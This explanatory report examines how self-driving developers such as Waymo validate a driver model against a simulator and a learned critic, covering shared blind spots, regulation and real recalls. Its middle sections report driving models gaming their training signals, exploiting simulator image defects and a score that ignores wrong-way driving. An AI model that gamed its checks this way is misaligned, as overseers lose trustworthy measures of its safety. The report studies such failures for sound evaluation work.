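A critic that misses the same violations as the riders looks better than it is. Missing the same faults as the driver is worse, because those faults can reach the road in a new release. This can happen when both roles come from one model or when the driver learns from the critic's scores inside the simulator, and Waymo does both.

### Why Waymo shares one model

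Waymo presents the common model as an advantage, writing of its three roles that "the power is in unity." Its early cars used separate models for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, which the company found unmaintainable at scale. A few large models can learn from far more data, and they learn what is relevant from that data instead of relying on engineers' assumptions. If the foundation model gets better at recognising electric scooters, for example, all three roles can benefit.

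The roles can also use the same lists of objects and road layouts. The model that runs in the car is structured like the foundation model, which Waymo says helps it retain more of the larger model's ability. Waymo also expects to fix faults faster, because the critic can flag them and later check the repairs with little human work.

The driver assistance company comma.ai shares models for a similar reason. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) often train the model that generates the simulated road together with the model that supplies the correct driving response, so both can use the same learned representations.

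Waymo still wants checks on its models. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that even the best models hallucinate and that a car cannot "refresh" after a mistake. Axios noted that the standards Waymo recommends also favour a company with its head start. Waymo has not published a comparison of shared and separate models, which would show how much each role gains from sharing.

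### Koopman's and Cummings's objections

Philip Koopman objects that developers do not fully understand the risks of relying on synthetic data. "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" he asked in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*. Suppose the simulator generates a cyclist who never wobbles, the driver passes too close, and the critic approves the pass because there was no contact. The outputs of all three roles are consistent, but none has been checked against how real cyclists move.

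Missy Cummings told Axios that using simulated data both to build and to validate world models is "the ultimate in hubris" and will lead to deaths. She argued that developers can learn whether a world model is good enough only through testing, and that they test too little.

Waymo replied with its crash record over 127 million rider-only miles. That record is evidence that the company's methods have not produced a dangerous driver so far. It is weaker evidence about the Waymo World Model, because Waymo probably drove most of those miles before announcing the model. Waabi pointed to its 99.7% realism score, which compares simulated driving with real driving, but the examples Waabi has published are all routine.

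Cummings's objection is stronger for validating a model than for building one. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on real driving and 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator, some with random steering and speeds. They gave the model paths from 540 real Waymo recordings and measured how far its generated video departed from those paths. The error fell from 1.18 without the simulated clips to 0.86 with them, while the real video scored 0.58. The simulated data improved the model, but measuring the improvement required real recordings. For reckless driving, the team had no matching recordings and relied on people's votes about which video looked more realistic and followed the path better.

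### How a shared blind spot multiplies missed failures

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more components fail for the same reason, so that one does not catch the other's error. The share of encounters that end in an undetected failure is:

P(undetected) = P(driver fails) × P(critic misses it, given that the driver fails)

Suppose the driver mishandles a hazard in 1% of encounters, or 1,000 times in 100,000. If an independent critic misses 5% of those failures, 50 go undetected. If the critic shares the driver's blind spot and misses 60%, 600 go undetected, which is twelve times as many even though the driver's failure rate hasn't changed.

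The critic might still catch 95% of the failures of another company's driver, so a test on those failures would not reveal the problem. Developers need to test the critic on failures of the driver it will judge.

Sharing could still be worthwhile if it made the driver much better. With a 60% miss rate, the driver would have to fail one-twelfth as often, in only 0.083% of encounters, to bring undetected failures back down to 0.05%. If sharing raised the miss rate only to 10%, halving the driver's failures would be enough. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which case is closer to Waymo's.

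### Programs written separately can still fail together

Separate development does not guarantee independent failures either. The classic evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write their own versions of a program and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. Reliability calculations for this method assumed that the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

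Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program passed 200 random tests before the experiment and then ran on a million more. Another program, which had already been through several million tests, supplied the correct answers.

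Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests, including six that never failed. However, two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests, a figure derived from the study's test statistic. In two tests, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, and rounding led to wrong answers in borderline cases. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with other programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

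The same could happen to a driver and a critic. Suppose visibility is poor in 10% of encounters and both do worse in those encounters.

| Visibility | Encounters | Driver's failure rate | Failures | Critic's miss rate | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 | 2% | 9 |
| Poor | 10,000 | 5.5% | 550 | 32% | 176 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 18.5% | 185 |

If testers staged faults evenly across all encounters, they would measure a 5% miss rate for the critic and expect 50 undetected failures. The actual number would be 185, even if the only thing the driver and critic had in common was that both perform worse in poor visibility.

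Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The comparison with driving is also loose, because the programs in the experiment all did the same task with the same data, while a critic has a different task from the driver and can use what happened later in the log. On the other hand, Waymo's driver and critic have a common origin, unlike the students' programs.

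### World models trained on safe driving

Separately developed simulators can also share an error through their training data. Ordinary driving datasets contain almost no crashes, so a model trained on them has few examples of a dangerous situation leading to one. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured the effect on two research models, Vista and GEM.

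The researchers had each model continue 100 dashcam videos of real crashes from half a second before impact. They supplied the car's recorded path but not the movements of other road users. Vista generated a collision in 9 scenes and GEM in 12. In most of the others, the simulated car left the recorded path, or the gap between the vehicles stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

Even a perfect critic would not flag most of these crashes, because the simulator did not generate them. A second simulator of the same kind would not help much. If Vista and GEM missed crashes independently, together they would still miss 80% of them.

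The Wisconsin group then trained its own model on videos of both routine driving and accidents. This model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 accident scenes. Those scenes came from the same collection as some of its training data, which probably helped, but the difference from the other two models is too large to dismiss. It also generated false collisions in 8% of 50 safe clips from that collection, compared with 2% for the other two models.

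These results apply to Vista and GEM. Waymo has not published a similar test of its own world model, but it acknowledges that driving without a human "reveals novel situations that humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

### How a driver learns the errors of its critic and simulator

Reinforcement learning creates a further problem because it changes the driver in whatever way raises its score. Suppose that passing a cyclist with plenty of room deserves 8 points and passing close deserves 6. If the critic's errors are random and average out to zero, the wide pass still scores higher on average. But if the critic always overrates the close pass by 3 points, the close pass gets 9 and training favours it. A simulated cyclist who never wobbles makes the mistake worse, since the close pass never causes a crash.

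*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) shows mathematically that random reward errors with an average of zero add noise to training but do not bias its direction. This noise shrinks as the number of runs grows, so more simulation reduces the effect of random errors but not of consistent ones.

Goff and colleagues found that their driver exploited their simpler simulator, which shifted recorded images to show the road from a new position. The shifting left visible defects that depended on how far the simulated car was from its recorded path. The driver learned to use these defects to work out which way to steer. Real camera images contain no such defects, so this skill is useless on the road.

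A driver can also exploit a rule-based critic. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, examined NAVSIM's original score, which gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They moved paths into lanes for oncoming traffic and kept the scored properties almost the same. The cars travelled an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way, but the score changed by only 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. After developers trained a model called ReCogDrive on this score, its average score rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but its result for driving in the correct direction fell from 0.980 to 0.967.

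The next experiment tested whether the improvements depended on how the simulator moves the car. NAVSIM uses a simulated controller that follows the planned path approximately and can smooth out abrupt changes. The alternative moves the car exactly as planned. The table gives the change in score after reinforcement learning, measured in closed loop over 288 scenes.

| Driving model | With the controller | Following the plan exactly |
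|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

When tested with the controller, Qwen-Drive left the road 66 times before training and 27 times after. Without the controller, the number rose from 26 to 111. A developer who tested only with the controller would have reported a clear safety improvement. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the controller may hide faults in the plans, but they did not isolate the cause. A real car also has a controller, so neither set of results predicts its performance on the road.

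NoRD improved under both conditions and also got better at driving in the correct direction. Choosing from a fixed set of paths derived from human driving may have protected it, but it also started from a lower score and had more room to improve.

### When a better score means more collisions

A second Toyota study, *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect on collisions. It adapted a publicly released driving model to a new vehicle, first training it to imitate human driving in that vehicle and then comparing three kinds of reinforcement learning. The closed-loop test used 90 short events in a generated world, half of them chosen because the released model had failed in an open-loop test.

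| Training | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation only | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then training on the open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then training in the generated world | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then the researchers' method | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

The model trained on the open-loop score had the best score but also the most collisions. The score covers the whole planned path, but the car follows only the first half second or so before planning again. Making the first part of a recorded human path 1 metre per second faster changed the score by less than 0.001. The trained model tended to speed up at the start of each plan, and the excess speed built up with each new plan. Imitation had already introduced most of this fault, so the score's insensitivity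 to early speed explains why further training didn't remove the fault better than it explains why collisions increased.

The researchers' own method scores the movement that results from repeated planning and rewards the car for keeping its initial changes of speed within the range that people use. On the public NAVSIM data, training on the open-loop score did not cause this harm. Success rose from 88.3% to 89.6%, and collisions fell from 4.4% to 3.1%. The damage therefore depends on the data and the starting model as well as the score.

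Learned critics also produce mixed results. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), cars trained with several existing vision-language rewards stayed almost still, which kept their collision rates low. The study's own reward, which also uses vision-language models, did better, with the lowest collision rate and the best navigation in a comparison with similar driving rewards. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) used learned predictions of path quality to guide two driving models. Average scores rose in both closed-loop simulators, but collisions increased slightly in one.

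All of this evidence comes from research models. Waymo has not published scores for its driver from a critic or simulator that it kept out of training, so outsiders cannot tell whether the driver has learned such errors.

### Held-out critics and simulators

Developers can detect this problem by keeping one critic or simulator out of training. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards for robots, describes the usual warning sign, in which the training score keeps improving while a held-out measure gets worse.

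*LaWanle* (2026) shows the value of a second simulator. After further training on new data, two versions of a driving model raised their pass rates on turns in the Odyssey simulator by about 8 and 9 percentage points, but neither improved in HUGSIM or AlpaSim. A control version trained for just as long without the new data gained about 5 points in Odyssey. The uncertainty was large, but much of the apparent benefit of the new data may have come from longer training.

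In *Beyond the Benchmark*, the researchers' method did about as well in the generated world as the version trained there, although it never used that world for training. Its success is therefore unlikely to come from exploiting that world's defects. However, training and testing used the same kind of driving score, so only the simulator was held out, not the critic.

A held-out test becomes less independent each time engineers use it to choose between versions. Suppose they compare 20 equally good versions, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The winner will score almost 2 points above average by luck alone. Engineers can avoid this with a final test that nobody used during development, but only the first time they use it.

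### Different models, sensors and labels

A different model can help if it makes different mistakes. *MiraBench* (2026) changed robot tasks so that they should fail, then checked whether world models still generated a success. One model did so in 60.0% of about 30 clips, another in 37.9% and a third in none. The third would be a useful check on the first, but developers would have to test both to know that. The third model's true rate could still be as high as about 10%, because it was tested on only 29 clips.

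If one language model writes all the critics in a voting group, they may share its mistakes. Building many critics and letting them vote is tempting because extra versions of a program now cost much less to write with language models, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

The failures a critic can catch depend on its input as much as on its design. If the driver's perception misses a pedestrian and the critic works from the driver's list of objects, the critic will miss the pedestrian too. A critic could find the pedestrian by analysing the raw lidar data separately or by using later images in which the pedestrian is closer. Waymo's combination of cameras, lidar and radar helps the driver detect pedestrians, but it does not make the critic independent if both rely on the same encoder to combine the readings. No one has published a measurement of how many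 more failures a critic with separate perception would catch.

Another option is to give the critic a reference answer. In NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a large reasoning model compares the driver's explanation of its decision with a reference explanation from the dataset. The critic does not have to work out the right response alone, but it will repeat any error in the reference.

Human labels can supply that reference if people really made them. In DriveCritic, GPT-5 labelled many of the training pairs, so its errors could pass into the critic. People also need to judge real driving video that the critic did not flag. If they only watch simulated scenes, they may accept a cyclist who looks real but moves in ways real cyclists don't.

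### Physical tests and road outcomes

Tests with real objects can expose errors that the simulator and critic share. The Wisconsin researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart and used each of two world models to choose between continuing and braking. Once the dummy had begun to cross, their own model chose braking in all 30 decisions and Vista in 9. Before the dummy began to cross, their model braked unnecessarily in 3 of 30 decisions and Vista in none. A person drove the van at low speed throughout, so the test measured the models' choices but not how well they could control a vehicle.

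*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* notes that few academic groups have access to real vehicles, and that existing results are hard to compare because they come from different vehicles, sensors and situations. Developers also need to repeat physical tests as the driver changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that a changed driver gets into. A simulator that matched the road well for one release of the driver may therefore match it less well for the next.

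Road outcomes are the evidence least vulnerable to shared errors, because a crash happens whether or not the critic detects the danger. However, they arrive late, and a new release needs many miles before its safety record is informative. Outside assessors can act earlier, but they need raw recordings or their own tests, because they will miss the same problems as the developer if they rely on its simulator and critic.

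It may be impossible to prove that two highly reliable systems fail independently. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached that conclusion about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. A large shared blind spot would be much easier to find. Suppose a developer collects 20 of its driver's failures from crash reports, rider complaints and track tests, without using the critic. A critic that misses 5% of failures would miss about one of the 20, and a critic that misses 60% would miss about 12. If the 20 were typical of the driver's failures, they would be enough to tell these two critics apart. No developer has published such a result for a driver and critic that share a model.

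## How the evidence is combined in a decision to deploy

A self-driving company has to decide from road records, simulations and a critic's scores whether a release is safe enough to carry passengers. Waymo bases this decision on twelve criteria, which Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) set out in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. The standard in the paper's title allows for some risk, as long as society would accept it.

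### Waymo's twelve criteria

Six of the criteria deal only with how the car behaves in traffic.

| Criterion | Evidence | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start | A reference driver, with a minimum score for each group of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Real collisions, plus simulated ones from replays | A human benchmark, at each level of severity |
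| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scenario tests, and monitoring of real or simulated driving | Minimum scores and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the setting |
| High-severity scenarios | Foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury | Requirements for coverage and driving skill |

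The other six cover system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, bugs, risk management and monitoring in service. Engineers rate each bug by its worst plausible outcome, and they track any risk above "very low" until someone resolves it. Staff who monitor the cars can suspend all or part of the service.

Waymo predicts collision risk from both the road record and counterfactual simulations, so the prediction depends partly on how the simulations model other drivers. Waymo also includes data from earlier releases that it considers still relevant, because a new release has too few miles of its own. But if the new release merges differently from its predecessor, the old merging data may no longer apply.

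Engineers turn traffic law into testable requirements, then estimate how often the driver breaks the most important rules, per mile or per encounter. A critic has to find those violations in the logs, and if it missed half of them, the estimated rate would be half the true rate.

The assessment of vulnerable road users draws on events from all the other criteria, along with separate analyses of how often and how the cars encounter them. A simulated collision with a cyclist could therefore count towards predicted collision risk, vulnerable road users and high-severity scenarios. When these criteria share events, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

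Waymo also considers how often it discovers new high-severity scenarios, which is useful for estimating how often unfamiliar ones will occur. If reviewers sort 200 serious conflicts into types and 10 of the types appear only once, a standard statistical estimate is that about 5% (10/200) of future serious conflicts will be of a type they have not seen. The estimate applies only to similar driving, so a move to a snowy city could raise the share sharply.

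### Combining the results by judgement

Waymo does not add the results up into one risk figure. Favarò and colleagues argue that no single method covers every source of harm, and that a complete numerical total is not currently possible. Some of the obstacles are clear from the criteria. Collision avoidance tests do not reflect how often each conflict occurs on the road, a security weakness has no known crash rate, and adding overlapping criteria would count some events more than once.

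A total could hide a rise in crashes with cyclists if other crashes fell by more, as with the scenario groups in collision avoidance testing. Reviewers who look at the results for each type of crash separately can delay the release until engineers fix the problem.

The committee could also approve the release, because no criterion takes formal priority over the others. Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked a release or restricted service, but give no details. Without a fixed rule for combining the results, two careful committees could reach different decisions from the same evidence.

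The paper also gives no numerical targets. Waymo sets its own before each evaluation, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum values, but only after they have agreed on what to measure. Until then, outsiders can see what kinds of evidence Waymo considers, but not how good the results must be.

Three groups share responsibility for the decision:

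1. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports on how the release performed.
2. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release.
3. The Safety Board approves the targets beforehand and makes the final decision.

The board can approve a release with conditions. For example, it can exclude driving in dense fog, limit total mileage, allow fewer miles in a less familiar city, or introduce the release to the fleet in stages.

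Limiting mileage reduces the harm from a mistaken approval. At the rates given earlier, a release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would cause about 11 more of them a month if it drove Waymo's whole fleet. If it drove only 5% of the fleet's miles, it would cause about one more every seven weeks. But detecting the problem from crashes alone would then take months, so a staged introduction depends on faster signals, such as near misses that the critic flags.

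### The safety framework and the safety case

Waymo's safety framework is the process its staff apply to each release, including the methods, criteria and chain of approval. Its safety case is the argument that following this process consistently keeps the risk acceptable. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition of a safety case from the industry standard UL 4600: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence".

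Under the framework, engineers check whether a release did at least as well as the reference driver. In the safety case, Waymo has to justify using that reference driver and show that the scenarios cover enough of what the car will meet. A release could pass every test and still have a weak safety case if the tests left out an important hazard.

People who set out to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this concern, citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. To reduce the bias, Waymo has a separate team write the safety case. The owners of the methods check that it describes their work correctly, and another reviewer looks for bias. These people can catch a colleague's mistake, but they all work inside the company and so share its interest in deploying.

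### What developers and authorities each do

Waymo supplies the driver, the simulator and the critic, and decides when to deploy. Whether an authority has to agree depends on the country. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts type approval in Europe with self-certification in the United States. Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Under self-certification, manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the regulator can investigate or order a recall later.

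New international rules have to work with both systems. In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries adopted the same requirements under two existing agreements, as The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains. Countries accept each other's approvals under the 1958 agreement, but not under the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China have joined.

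| Rules | Work of the developer | Work of the authority | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (1958 agreement) | Tests the car, writes a safety case and monitors it in service | Audits the developer, assesses the evidence and grants approval | Adopted in June; entry into force expected in January 2027 |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (1998 agreement) | Much the same | Depends on each country's own system | Adopted in June; countries still have to put it into national law |
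| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Tests the car and documents that it is free of unreasonable risk | Assesses the evidence and grants type approval | In force, with a consolidated text from March 2026 |
| US federal rules | Certifies its own vehicles and reports crashes | Investigates and can order recalls | No federal approval of driving software before deployment |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Applies for authorisation and takes responsibility for how the car drives | Authorises vehicles and investigates incidents | Passed, with full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

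Reports differ on when the UN regulation takes effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gives a date roughly one month after the vote. François Guichard, secretary of the UN working party that prepared the rules, told the news agency AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. His date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives countries six months to object.

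GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page that collects UN documents, lists the "pillars" of the UN method: virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after deployment. For the motorway cut-in, a developer could simulate thousands of gaps and speeds, repeat some of them on a track with a dummy vehicle, and use road logs to check that the simulated cut-ins resemble real ones. An authority could then ask for a few more track tests to confirm the results.

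The rules contain few fixed pass marks. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on strict tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This approach suits a fast-changing technology, but each authority must judge whether a developer's argument is convincing. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, describes the rules as a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

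A US vote for the rules does not make them law, because the 1998 agreement only requires a country that votes in favour to start its own process for considering them. NHTSA was still discussing the subject with the UN working group in October 2026, when it submitted a list of possible chapters that included safety cases, testing methods and driverless deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo had proposed in 2021 that US manufacturers certify their own safety cases, which would add a formal argument for safety without requiring approval in advance.

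The human standard also differs. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. The UN rules refer to a competent human driver, and the UK act refers to careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's crash benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is not enough to meet any of these standards.

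Nolte and colleagues criticise the EU regulation for defining what makes a risk unreasonable without defining risk or safety. The word "overall" in the definition also leaves it unclear whether being safer than a careful driver on average makes up for a specific fault, such as approaching schools too fast.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

Under the UN rules, developers must show that their virtual test tools are credible before relying on the results. London argues in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that the draft rules made simulation an essential part of the safety case. London works for rFpro, which sells simulators, but the UN's own summary also lists virtual testing as a requirement.

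The EU regulation already had credibility requirements when the European Commission adopted it in 2022. It names five properties to assess:

- **Capability:** what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how closely it reproduces real measurements.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
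- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the tests and conditions in question.

Waabi's realism score, for example, is evidence of accuracy but not of fitness for testing emergency braking on ice.

How accurate a simulation must be also depends on its purpose. Siemens, which sells simulation software, distinguishes between using simulation to estimate the safety of the full system and using it to find challenging scenarios for physical tests. A simulator that places other cars 2 metres too close could still suggest useful track tests, but it would be a poor basis for estimating a crash rate.

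An amendment to the global rule, proposed two weeks before the UN vote, would have developers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A toolchain is the full set of programs behind a virtual test, such as those that model traffic, sensors and the car's physics. An authority with this document can reject a result outside the stated limits without inspecting every program.

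The UN's guidance on interpreting the rules was still under revision in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also reports that officials at a workshop discussed replacing physical tests with virtual ones in vehicle rules more generally, but had yet to agree on levels of credibility, safety margins, or the qualifications authorities need to assess a simulation. An authority without that expertise would have to rely on the developer's account of its own simulator.

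### A driving test from outside the company

The University of Michigan group behind the Autoware tests described earlier wants an independent examiner to run the tests itself. Liu and colleagues proposed two such tests in 2025. In the Driver Licensing Test, the car faces set situations at several levels of difficulty. In the Driving Intelligence Test, it drives whole routes in simulated traffic, and the examiner estimates its crash rate. Liu and colleagues give the full method in the October 2026 version, where they rename the Driver Licensing Test the Behavioral Competency Test.

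The two tests make up for each other's limitations. The licensing test does not measure how often a missing skill matters on the road, and a driver can get a good average on the driving intelligence test despite a serious weakness in a rare situation.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in both versions of the licensing test, but not the same 6.

| Skill | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
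| Responding to a car that cuts in | Failed 14 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 |
| Responding to a car that drifts over from the next lane | Failed 7 of 46 cases | Passed all 36 |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | Passed all 53 cases | Failed, with a collision in 3% of runs |
| Merging into a roundabout | Passed all 40 cases | Failed, with a collision in 7% of runs |

The researchers changed the number of cases for three of these skills, so the different results show that a pass can depend on which cases the examiner picks, not that Autoware improved at some skills and got worse at others. Both versions give exactly the same crash rate from about 3,500 laps, so the 2026 figure appears to come from the earlier runs.

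The pass mark is strict because a single collision means failure. Liu and colleagues ran each of the 783 cases in the 2026 version three times, so a driver with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision in each run would have only about a 10% chance of passing.

Even so, the test covers only a sample of possible situations. Liu and colleagues assume that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones, especially easier ones. This is questionable, because Li, Sifakis and colleagues found that most of the eight driving systems they tested were not that consistent.

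The 2026 version also scores caution, which a simple count of collisions leaves out. Autoware overreacted to the cut-in vehicle in 81% of cases, and it usually waited several seconds after a pedestrian had left a crosswalk before moving on. Liu and colleagues treat this behaviour as a fault because sudden or unnecessary braking can cause a rear-end crash.

In these simulations, the researchers bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true positions of other road users. The results therefore cover its decisions but not whether it would have detected the pedestrian. A test of a commercial car has to cover both perception and decisions.

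The researchers demonstrated such a test on a track with a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5, a driver assistance system. They attached only a satellite positioning device to the car and needed no data from Tesla. The car avoided a dummy vehicle turning left and a dummy child crossing the road in all ten cases. With so few tests, its true failure rate in such cases could be as high as 26%.

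A track test needs only the car, but the driving intelligence test covers many simulated miles, so the driving software has to be connected to a simulator. The researchers could do this with Autoware because its code is public. They would need Waymo's software, and the company's help running it, to test Waymo's driver the same way.

### How practitioners decide that testing is sufficient

Waymo's difficulty in combining evidence appears to be common. Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026). The interviews, each about an hour long, covered how the companies plan tests, produce evidence and decide when to stop testing.

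The participants described practical ways to produce more and better evidence, such as adding scenarios from road logs and making simulations more realistic. But they had no generally effective way to decide what counts as safe enough, or to argue convincingly that a learned driving system meets it. Song and colleagues conclude that judging whether the evidence is sufficient is a more fundamental problem than producing more of it.

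Companies combine test requirements, collision results, scenario coverage and mileage with engineers' experience. One participant described releasing software in stages with mileage targets, while another stressed that it is hard to know how many road miles are enough. Two said that time and resources also affect how much testing they do. A deadline can therefore influence the decision even when nobody has formally lowered a safety target.

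The study is good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are. The researchers found seven of the nine participants through their own contacts, and none worked in the United States, where Waymo developed its process. They also relied on the participants' accounts of what their companies do, without an independent check.

### In-house evaluation and outside examiners

Developers have good reasons to do most of the evaluation themselves. They have the logs, know how the driver works, and need results often enough to guide their engineers. Favarò and colleagues stress the technical knowledge of the people who run each method. They also point out that the right targets depend on the vehicle, the city and the fleet size, and that the methods keep changing. A fixed outside test could soon be out of date, and developers may not want to hand over software that competitors would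 like to see.

Outside examiners have less stake in the result. They can also give different companies the same test, which would help because, according to one participant in Song and colleagues' study, developers rarely publish comparable results. Liu and colleagues add that the public needs assessments it can trust, citing a survey in which only 13% of US drivers said they would trust a ride in a self-driving car. Independent bodies already crash-test ordinary cars.

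Liu and colleagues also object that Waymo's published method evaluates parts of the system separately, whereas an examiner should test the car as a whole. This objection is only partly fair, because Waymo's collision avoidance tests and crash estimates do assess the complete driver. Their complaint that outsiders cannot inspect the details of companies' tests is stronger, since Waymo has not published its targets or how each release performed against them.

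An examiner could check a developer's work by repeating only part of it. Suppose a developer reports that its driver passed a million simulated cases. If the examiner reruns 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds no failures, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the reported passes are wrong. But rerunning them in the developer's simulator would repeat any error in that simulator.

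To find such errors, the examiner could stage some of the cases on a track. The 2020 pedestrian tests in California completed about 25 runs in half a day. At that pace, 300 runs would take six days of driving, plus time to set up the equipment. That is a modest effort for a major release but too slow for every software update. Track tests would also leave out conflicts that are too dangerous to stage and hazards that the developer never included in its million cases.

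## Failures in service that the tests had not prevented

Software that Waymo had approved for driverless service still failed on public roads in 2025 and 2026. The company recalled its software over how it handled stopped school buses, freeway construction zones and flooded roads, and a power cut in San Francisco left dozens of its cars standing in junctions.

For each failure, the questions are whether the simulator had produced the condition, whether the critic had a requirement that covered it, how soon road driving revealed the problem, and whether Waymo checked the repair in simulation and then confirmed it on the road. Waymo has published little about its simulated tests of these conditions, so it is unclear whether it ran a test that was too easy, misjudged the result of a good test, or ran no test.

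### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and to stay stopped, and Georgia has a similar law. The bus also swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and down its side while children were getting off. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October, which it describes in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA considered earlier cases highly likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

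The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district to review video from its bus cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, Waymo's cars had been passing stopped buses since the first week of classes in August, but no bus driver had reported it. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras had recorded 19 violations by 14 November.

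Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to block priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on because the software calculated that it was in the bus's way.

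Waymo designed its cars to stop for school buses, but to catch this fault, a critic would also have had to check that the car stayed stopped until the bus's signals were off. The simulation would have had to run that long too, because the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. Waymo hasn't disclosed whether it tested the August release this way. Its approval process sets target rates for traffic violations, so it can approve a release that commits some violations.

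The fault appeared fairly quickly in road driving. Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September, the same day as the Atlanta case. It says its own field monitoring detected the event, but not whether a learned critic or a person picked it out. In October, its engineers found the cause while studying a rise in such events, and they updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. By then the fleet had driven about 18 million miles since mid-September.

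The fault may not explain all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, the first on 25 September, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not linked to it. The August violations also happened before most of the fleet had the new release.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the update before installing it, but did not describe the tests. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars. A district official told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*).

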